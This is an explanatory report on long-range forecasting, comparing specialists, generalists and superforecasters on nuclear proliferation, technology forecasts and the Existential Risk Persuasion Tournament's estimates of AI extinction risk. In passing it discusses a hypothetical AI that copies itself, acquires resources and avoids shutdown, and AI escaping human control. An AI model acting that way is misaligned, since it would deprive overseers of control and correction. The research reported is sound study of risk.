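Tetlock had also asked small groups of forecasters some much longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and the last of the 25-year forecasts reached their end date in 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including eleven specialists in nuclear proliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries) and nine in border disputes and secession. One person could be both kinds of specialist. The researchers call the others generalists, but they were educated people without the relevant specialism,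 not superforecasters.

In both years the forecasters gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. By 2022 India, Pakistan and North Korea had tested weapons and declared themselves nuclear powers, and borders had changed in nine of the 40 cases.

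*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, compares the groups by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a random forecast about a country that went nuclear gives a higher probability than a random forecast about a country that didn't, with a tie counting as half. Pure guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

The AUC is the area under a curve that shows what would happen if a government acted on every forecast above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the real cases but raises more false alarms. If a government had acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30%, it would have caught 82% of the real cases and acted on 4% of the others. The curve plots these two percentages for every possible threshold.

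On proliferation, the specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at 25 years, while the generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. At 25 years, then, specialists put a pair in the wrong order about 3 times in 100 and generalists about 11 times. The average 25-year forecasts for individual countries show where the difference came from:

| Country | Specialists | Generalists | Declared nuclear power by 2022? |
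|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | no |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | no |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | no |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | no |

AUC measures only whether a forecaster ranks cases correctly. Someone who halved every probability would get the same score, so the researchers also counted false alarms. When specialists gave proliferation a probability above 50%, it did not happen 23% of the time (15 of 66 forecasts). For generalists the figure was 45% (37 of 83). The specialists also missed fewer of the countries that did go nuclear.

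The researchers had expected specialists to exaggerate dangers, since people who study a danger have a career interest in making it look serious. The proliferation specialists did overestimate the danger slightly, but by less than the generalists did, and specialists in border disputes expected too few changes. People suspect those who study AI risk of the same exaggeration. The study is a reason not to take that for granted, but a weak one, because some fields can attract worried people even if others don't.

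Specialist knowledge gave no advantage in forecasting border changes. Both groups' AUC fell from about 0.86 at five years to about 0.75 at 25. Specialists had given an average probability of 37% to the border changes that happened within 25 years, and generalists had given 41%.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that specialists have an edge when the causes of an event are regular but not obvious to everyone. Building a bomb takes known materials and a weapons programme, and governments weigh fairly similar threats and penalties when they decide whether to start one. Borders change for many local reasons, and an expert on Quebec may know little about Ethiopia and Eritrea. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea, which tested its first weapon nine years later,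 was five to ten years away. Judging by the pattern of forecasts, these reasons were common among the proliferation specialists.

### How strong is the proliferation result?

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's defects. It had few participants, used a crude measure of expertise, and gave people only about a minute per country. The answer scale moved in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to round down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. The researchers had also chosen slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and the period was fairly calm.

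Only three countries went nuclear, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year, so the specialists' success depends on about two episodes. The main statistical test treats 126 combinations of country, survey and period as separate observations, although the same countries appear repeatedly, which makes the result look more secure than it is.

The specialists kept their lead when the researchers counted only the hard cases, leaving out countries such as Sweden and Brazil that any newspaper reader could arguably have ruled out. This held whether the hard cases were just the three countries that went nuclear or also included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had built a bomb, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had then followed, it would have shrunk but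 not disappeared.

The most reasonable conclusion is that specialists can sometimes forecast better than other well-informed people, even over 25 years, and that people who cite the 2005 study to show that specialists never do are wrong. The border questions show that specialist knowledge doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

### The record of technology forecasts

Muehlhauser also looked for studies that had checked large numbers of long-range forecasts, mostly about technology, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 could describe a chess computer or something nobody had built by then. Forecasters seldom said how confident they were. Hardly any study compared the forecasters with a simple method or with less expert people answering the same questions, so a high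 score might only mean that the questions were easy.

The best-known set of forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight judges to rate the accuracy of these forecasts, and about 45% counted as accurate. The judges gave high marks to direct satellite broadcasting and widespread business use of computers, and some of the lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

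Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016) considers several readings of this sentence in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* and concludes that the two men probably expected about that many to come true. If so, they were hugely overconfident.

The 1967 forecasts on computers and communication were about 80% right, while those in every other field were less than about 50% right. Albright attributes the difference to a trend that forecasters could follow, since computing power was already rising and its cost falling in 1967. The economist John Kay adds that someone who projected the pace of the 1960s forward would have overestimated change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, and underestimated it only in electronics.

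Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar difference. They had ten senior army scientists score 81 forecasts about the year 2020, drawn from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

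They also report two studies by other researchers with very different results:

| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 | judges rated it a good prediction that had come true | about 45% |
| 81 military technologies | 20 to 29 | a working system exists anywhere by 2020, with credit for partial success | 76% |
| 18 developments in mental health care | 30 | it happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72% |
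| Technology forecasts from many sources | 11 or more | it happened close to the predicted date | 14% |

The figures differ so much largely because the researchers scored different things. Fye and colleagues (2013), who reported the 14% figure in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as correct only if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A technology predicted for 20 years ahead had to arrive between year 14 and year 26. Kott and Perconti accepted any date up to the deadline and required only a tested prototype. They also removed the original authors' caveats and acknowledge that they did not count important technologies nobody had predicted. A forecaster can therefore score well by their method by making only safe predictions, even if those predictions miss the most important invention.

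Open Philanthropy paid for a larger study. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts on subjects including technology, population, energy and the economy from 16 documents, most from the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. Researchers could establish what had happened in only 435 cases, and Mullins analysed 423 of them. Forecasts that extended a trend did better than those that relied on expert opinion, and forecasts about the economy did worst. Forecasts more than twenty years ahead were no less accurate than ten-year ones, but Mullins allowed a wider margin of error for the longer ones. Muehlhauser found enough problems with the scoring to advise against drawing major conclusions from the study.

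Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The pioneers of flight and rocketry similarly knew what could be built but were poor at predicting when. The study compared forecasting methods rather than groups of people, so it doesn't show that specialists beat generalists on either question.

*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) compared people with different amounts of knowledge, using two large surveys of experts on future technology, a German one from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. Respondents rated their own knowledge of each topic. The more expert they considered themselves, the more optimistic they were, especially about whether an innovation would become a reality. Among those who rated themselves highest, experts in business were more optimistic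 than those in universities or government. Tichy attributes the optimism to personal involvement and a tendency to underestimate how hard it is to put an invention into use. But many of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the surveys could not show how wrong the top specialists or their colleagues were. Tichy recommends mixed panels, which would be sensible whichever group was more accurate.

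Old predictions about AI do not show whether specialists forecast better than generalists. Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts depended on the spreadsheet error that Grace found, and even a correct comparison would have shown only whether the two groups predicted similar dates, not which group was right.

### What carries over to a danger with no precedent

By 1988, proliferation specialists could study several countries that had built nuclear weapons and others, including Sweden, that had started programmes and given them up. They never got the quick feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition, but they had reliable signs to look for. Tetlock and colleagues think four questions might have been enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts: whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, whether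 an alliance could reassure it, and whether sanctions or aid could change its mind. Nobody can draw up such a list for AI catastrophe from past cases, because there have been none.

One question in the 1997 survey comes closer to that situation. It asked for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. That had not happened since 1945, when only one country had such weapons. Proliferation specialists gave 5% for the first ten years and 11% for 25 years, while generalists gave 13% and 18%. Nobody used one in either period, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, they would have scored worse. But this was a single outcome, and the difference at 25 years is small enough to be chance. The two groups' averages for the full century were nearly the same, at 40% and 42%.

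Forecasts of nuclear use depended much more on the forecaster's opinion of nuclear deterrence than on specialist knowledge. People who thought deterrence was fragile gave far higher probabilities of nuclear use, with a correlation of 0.77 for forecasts covering a century. Specialists and generalists held almost identical average views on how fragile it was, so studying the subject had not settled the dispute. On proliferation, where there were past cases to learn from, the same opinion was unrelated to people's forecasts. These results come from only 34 people, but they suggest that without past cases, forecasters rely on their general view of how the world works, which specialists can disagree about as much as anyone.

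Long-range estimates also need some arithmetic that people often get wrong. If an event has the same probability *p* every year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

A risk of 1% a year therefore becomes 63% over a century. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in the next five years should give it about 41% over 25 years, if the risk stays constant. Most forecasters in the study raised their estimates too little for longer periods, and proliferation specialists came closest to the formula. This skill could apply to a new danger, because it doesn't depend on past cases. But the formula may not fit AI, since the yearly risk could rise or fall sharply as the systems change.

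Specialist knowledge is most likely to help with the parts of an AI forecast that have a history, such as how fast computing costs will fall or which countries will be able to build the most advanced systems. Information technology has been one of the easier subjects to forecast, though recent AI progress surprised domain experts, and surprised superforecasters even more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* No comparable record exists for the later steps, such as whether a very capable system would try to escape human control and whether people could stop it. Specialists did well on proliferation and superforecasters did well on one-year questions, but neither result shows who would judge those later steps better.

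## What happened when AI experts and superforecasters debated extinction?

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated how likely AI and other dangers were to wipe out humanity, and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and Ezra Karger, organised the event and called it the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Karger is an economist and a superforecaster.

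Karger explains the reasons for the project in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. People who wanted a number for the risk of extinction had mostly relied on individuals such as the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated in his book *The Precipice* that AI had a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. There had been a few surveys of experts, but nobody had asked superforecasters.

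### Who took part

The superforecasters had earned the title in Tetlock and Mellers's earlier tournament or placed near the top of later ones. To find experts, the organisers advertised, wrote to university departments, research laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, and asked their contacts to spread the word. About 500 people applied. Two analysts used applicants' publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third settled disagreements.

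Karger calls the group a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach and willing to spend four months on the project. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of that movement try to do as much good as they can, and many consider AI a grave danger. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the institute, counts eight graduate students and one professor among the 14 experts on that subject and says they are unlikely to represent the field.

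The people who declined to take part may have skewed the sample in either direction. Some of the most worried experts may have preferred to work on the dangers instead. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

### How the tournament worked

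Everyone had to estimate the main risks, usually for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive. Participants also answered some of 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much developers would spend on training the largest AI system.

In the first stage, participants worked alone. In the second, superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams. The organisers then merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and in the last stage each team read what the other teams had concluded. Participants could revise their estimates throughout and had to explain them, and together they wrote more than five million words.

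For the short-run questions, the organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that rewards people for stating what they really believe. One common rule of this kind imposes a penalty of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is *q* should expect a penalty of

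(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so it pays to be honest.

Such a rule is of little use for forecasts of extinction by 2100. Hardly anyone will think harder today for ten dollars in 2100, and nobody could pay or collect after an extinction. Even without the wait, the incentive would be weak, because under the rule above, a person who believes 3% but states 0.38% raises their expected penalty by only 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly.

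The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Participants gave their own estimate, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned rewards for predicting well. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people whose pay depended on matching superforecasters did about as well on short-run questions as people whose pay depended on the outcome, and both did better than people with neither incentive. But that experiment used questions that superforecasters were known to be good at. Nobody knows whether superforecasters or experts are accurate about extinction, so the method may reward people for knowing others' opinions rather than for understanding the danger.

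The participants who best predicted others' opinions also gave lower estimates of every risk. This would support the low estimates if people who are good at predicting opinions were also good at predicting the distant future. However, the superforecasters led because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

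The organisers also paid for persuasion. Team members voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

### The estimates

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
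|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 | 2.6 |
| Pathogens, natural or engineered | 1.01% | 0.012% | 84 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 | 0.5 |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 | 0 |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 | 5 |

*For AI, pathogens and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that danger. For any cause, they are all the experts together.*

Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. As a ratio, however, their gap on nuclear war was almost the same as their gap on AI, and their gap on pathogens was ten times as large. The pathogen figure is uncertain because only seven specialists answered the final survey. They also never debated the question, because the organisers feared that someone would write down a dangerous idea and kept it out of the discussions.

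The experts gave far higher estimates than the superforecasters for every danger that people might create, not just AI. The two groups agreed on asteroids and similar dangers, which Karger takes as evidence that experts do not inflate all small probabilities. Scientists can estimate from the past how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so both groups had a base rate to start from. The dangers that people might create have no record of causing extinctions, so forecasters may have relied on their general view of the world, as forecasters did about nuclear use in Tetlock's 25-year study.

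People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war. They may regard civilisation as fragile whatever the threat, or they may expect AI to make pandemics and wars more likely, so that one belief about AI raises all three estimates. Karger says the data can't separate the two explanations.

Both groups made these estimates before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and different question wording might have changed them considerably.

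### Why so few people changed their minds

When participants first answered in private, the AI experts' median for extinction was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start.

Karger sees little real convergence in this. The statistical test for convergence treats the forecasts as independent, but the forecasters had spent months talking to one another and reading the same news. Also, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger says those who stayed hardly changed their minds, so part of the fall in the experts' median may reflect who left.

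He read many of the arguments as they happened. In some, an expert would cite Ord's book, a superforecaster would reply that this was one random philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and neither would get any further. In others, one person would point out an overlooked fact and the other would revise a forecast. Some conversations impressed him, and others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

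Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for the lack of movement. They find it puzzling if the participants were carefully weighing clues about the distant future, as probability theory prescribes. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. Nobody will be marked down for a forecast about 2100, as they soon would be for a badly wrong forecast about next year.

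Two findings fit this explanation. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme answers to long-range questions but not to short-range ones, which they expected to be scored on. They also overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run, as people might if they had mostly noticed signs that others agreed with them.

Neither finding is decisive. Someone who sincerely believes the danger will come from much more powerful systems will also give ordinary answers about the next two years and alarming ones about 2100. People may overestimate how worried others are because they spend time among worried people. The explanation also applies to the superforecasters, who won't be penalized for a complacent forecast about 2100 either.

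The two sides' failure to converge is less surprising than it may seem, even if everyone reasoned well. In probability theory, evidence multiplies a person's odds by a number that measures how strongly it favours one possibility over the other. Raising a superforecaster from 0.38% to 3% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by about eight. The same evidence would move an AI expert who starts at 3% and judges it equally strong to about 20%. Both have learned the same thing, but they are now further apart in percentage points. Debate brings good reasoners together when one of them knows something the other doesn't, or when each treats the other's opinion as evidence. The expert who cited Ord was asking for that kind of deference, and the superforecaster refused.

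The format may also have been to blame. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant described spending about ninety minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details by the time they came. The dozen or so members of that participant's team mostly used anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that subjects this complicated could be discussed well in comment threads and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether putting people in opposing camps had made both camps more stubborn.

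The choice of experts explains the size of the gap better than it explains why the gap lasted. Experts recruited from other circles might have started closer to the superforecasters, but the ones who took part could still have changed their minds, unless people who volunteer for such a project tend to hold unusually firm views.

If poor engagement was the main obstacle, a smaller group with more time and a single subject should have done better.

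### Eight weeks on AI alone

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had given estimates at the low end of the tournament's range. The organisers found the concerned participants, who were domain experts, through the effective altruism movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

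The participants read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
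| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% may have had little to do with the debate. Several participants said that news about AI had changed their minds, and one or two people changing their estimates can shift the median in a group of 11. The study later appeared in a journal as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which the Forecasting Research Institute considers moderate evidence that they did not simply misunderstand each other. But the two groups had been chosen for their extreme views, so they were less likely to reach agreement than most people would be.

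The participants also considered about 40 cruxes, meaning events that would change their estimates if they happened. Most would be settled by 2030. One of the best would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

That crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance of happening. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

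0.1% = (0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × later estimate if there is no such finding)

The later estimate is about 0.09%. The sceptics therefore expected to hold almost the same view in 2030, although they had named something that would make them doubt it.

The same arithmetic limits how far any crux can narrow the disagreement. If both sides think an event equally likely, on average they will be as far apart after learning the answer as before. They can expect to move closer only over an event that one side thinks more likely than the other does, and such events were scarce. In the tournament, the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried gave similar answers to most short-run questions. Once many of the answers were known, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and worry about extinction.

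The 5% figure has two weaknesses. Participants considered the cruxes one at a time, and several surprises in the same direction might move people much further. Participants also had to predict how they would change their own minds, and Karger knows of no good evidence that people can do that.

One type of crux concerned other people's opinions rather than technology. The concerned participants expected to learn most from whether AI alignment researchers would change their minds by 2030, while the sceptics expected to learn most from whether superforecasters would. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both groups were willing to defer to people like themselves, but cared much less about a change of mind on the other side.

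### What the two sides disagreed about

The two sides disagreed about extinction even though both thought powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. In the 2023 study, the sceptics gave a 90% chance and the concerned participants an 88% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work. In the 2022 tournament, the experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060, a modest difference when the question is about 2100.

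The two groups in the tournament differed much more about what AI would do to the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 again, this time assuming that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median of the AI experts, only about twenty of whom answered, rose from 2% to 6%. The assumption narrowed the gap only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was not about whether such AI would exist by then.

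Over a thousand years, the two sides in the 2023 study seemed to agree. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within that time. Karger concludes that they disagree largely about when the danger will come.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because the question covered a much longer period and also included outcomes much milder than extinction. If the yearly risk were constant, the sceptics' 30% over the thousand years would imply about 2.7% before 2100, more than twenty times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe by then. They must have expected most of the danger to come later, or been thinking largely of the milder outcomes, or both.

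The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned participants' was 2045. Some sceptics thought that machines would need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that many less common tasks would still require people.

The sceptics also thought it more likely that people would develop powerful AI but hold back from using it widely, because of a coordinated decision or high costs. They gave this a 20% chance, while the concerned participants gave it 4%. The concerned participants were more optimistic than the sceptics about what life would be like if humanity survived. They tended to foresee either disaster or great success, while the sceptics tended to foresee a long series of mixed changes.

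The strongest argument for concern starts with the extinction of many large mammals on most continents as humans, a more intelligent species, spread across the world. Few people had set out to exterminate them. If AI becomes far more capable than people, its goals will matter more than ours, and nobody yet knows how to make sure those goals are safe. On this view, survival requires many things to go right.

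The best case for scepticism starts from how slowly the world usually changes and how hard it is to kill everyone. Teams in the tournament pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, where they would pose no threat to an AI, so it would have little reason to hunt them down. Governments and armies would also fight back. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps, since each step may be wrong and people seldom notice steps they have left out.

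The difficulty of killing everyone can explain only a small part of the gap in the tournament. Dividing each group's estimate for extinction by its estimate for catastrophe gives a rough chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction. The results are fairly close, at 25% for the AI experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, which depends little on how hard it is to reach people in remote villages.

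Much of the remaining disagreement depends on which outcome a person treats as the default. If survival requires five things to go right, each with a 90% chance, humanity has a 59% chance of surviving. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, the risk is about 3%. The concerned participants tended to reason in the first way and the sceptics in the second, and no short-term test will show which list of steps is right.

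Readers of the institute's account of the 2023 study argued over whether the concerned side's longer arguments should count against it. One reader thought the length was unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain it, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests an argument is weak.

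The reply is persuasive only if superforecasters can judge technical arguments about AI, and their forecasting records don't show that they can. The same reader also asked whether the concerned participants trust long arguments on other subjects or make an exception for AI. An exception would suggest that they are attached to the conclusion. The study covered only AI, so its results don't show whether they make one.

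## Which group has been more accurate about AI so far?

In the 2022 tournament, domain experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress in AI, but the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute published these scores in September 2025, using the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by the middle of that year. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons, and overall the two groups were about equally accurate. Nobody can yet score their extinction forecasts.

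### The overall scores

The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Both superforecasters and domain experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

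The close scores don't prove that the groups are equally skilled, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. If all the forecasters give an event a 1% chance and it doesn't happen, they all score well, and the result doesn't show which of them is better.

Simple rules also do well on questions of this kind. Individual participants failed to beat either a rule that assumes nothing will change or one that extends the current trend. The political experts in Tetlock's 2005 study had similar trouble.

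Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, because some people's overestimates offset other people's underestimates. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. Taking the median can't remove an error that most people share, and most participants erred in the same direction on AI.

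### AI moved faster than expected and climate technology slower

Three of the AI questions were about how well language models would score on standard tests. MATH has problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. A fourth question was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

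| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Neither group thought any of these outcomes likely. If each had been a yes-or-no question, scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and 1, the experts' average penalty would have been 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82. The experts would have done better than the superforecasters, but both would have done worse than someone who answered 50% every time, whose penalty would have been 0.25.

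Forecasts of spending were also too low. *xpt forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's figures for the cost of the largest AI training run with those of Epoch, a research group that tracks AI. Superforecasters put the cost at $35 million, while experts put it at $60 million, matching Epoch's figure. But both groups expected spending to grow by less than 20% a year, and the low end of Epoch's range was 34%. The experts included specialists in other dangers, so the comparison is only a loose test of AI expertise.

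Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts.

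In all these cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. They may have understood AI better, or they may have been optimistic about technology in their own fields, as Tichy found experts to be in the German and Austrian surveys. Optimism would have improved their forecasts on AI and worsened them on hydrogen. The errors on climate questions make it riskier to conclude from four AI questions that specialists are better judges of progress in general. They don't directly discredit the AI experts, since different people specialise in the two subjects.

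### How far the AI results should move a reader

Probability theory gives a way to turn the table into a change of opinion. Suppose a reader is deciding whether the experts or the superforecasters had the better picture of how fast AI would improve. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (probability the experts gave the outcome ÷ probability the superforecasters gave it)

If the four outcomes were independent, the reader could apply the rule four times and multiply the ratios:

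2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

(The unrounded ratios also give about 65.) A reader who started with even odds would end up more than 98% confident that the experts' view was more accurate.

But the four outcomes were not independent. Developers were training larger language models with better methods, which raised scores on all the tests at once. A superforecaster who gave the MMLU result a 7% chance would surely have raised that estimate after learning the MATH result. Multiplying the ratios counts one surprise about the pace of AI four times.

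At the other extreme, the four questions might provide no more evidence than one question of average strength, with a ratio equal to the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8 to 1. A reader who started from even odds would then be 74% confident in the experts. Using the Olympiad question instead, because it surprised both groups most, gives a ratio of 3.7 to 1 and 79% confidence.

The right figure is probably somewhat above 3 to 1 but far below 65 to 1, because the tests measure partly different skills. The difference matters most to readers who initially favoured the superforecasters. A reader who started at odds of three to one in the superforecasters' favour would become about 96% confident in the experts with a ratio of 65, but would be undecided with a ratio of 2.8.

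### From capability to catastrophe

Even 65 to 1 would be evidence about how fast AI improves, but the two sides disagree mainly about what happens afterwards. Both sides in the 2023 study expected AI to surpass people at nearly all important mental work by 2100. A superforecaster can admit to misjudging the speed of progress and still expect people to keep control of the resulting AI.

In the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction rose more than fourfold but stayed far below the experts'. This suggests that, by the superforecasters' own reasoning, faster progress is a reason to worry more, but not as much as the experts do.

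One habit of thought could still have caused both the low forecasts of AI progress and the low estimates of risk. Someone who expects the world to change slowly will tend to doubt both that AI will soon win mathematics medals and that it will kill a tenth of humanity. If that habit were a general weakness, the less accurate participants should also have been less worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the short-run questions and found no consistent relationship between accuracy and views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

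This result is some evidence against a link, but the test was blunt because it combined questions about AI and climate technology. Someone who expects rapid change would have done better on the AI questions and worse on the climate ones. These effects could offset each other and hide a real connection between accuracy on AI and worry about it. A score based only on AI questions would be a fairer test, but four surprises with one main cause would be too few to make it reliable.

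### Other contests between experts and forecasters

Superforecasters had underestimated AI before the tournament. From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to predict AI scores on MATH and other tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to forecast advanced AI, reports that both AI experts and superforecasters guessed too low. The superforecasters, recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind, made the largest errors. Steinhardt's predictions and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters were still too cautious.

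*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, with experts underestimating progress even more than the forecasters did. The two accounts may be describing different experts. The review gives weight to predictions by Steinhardt, a well-informed professor who may not be typical of the field. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also draws on a mid-2022 survey of machine-learning researchers. The experts' lead in the tournament may therefore not hold for every group of AI researchers.

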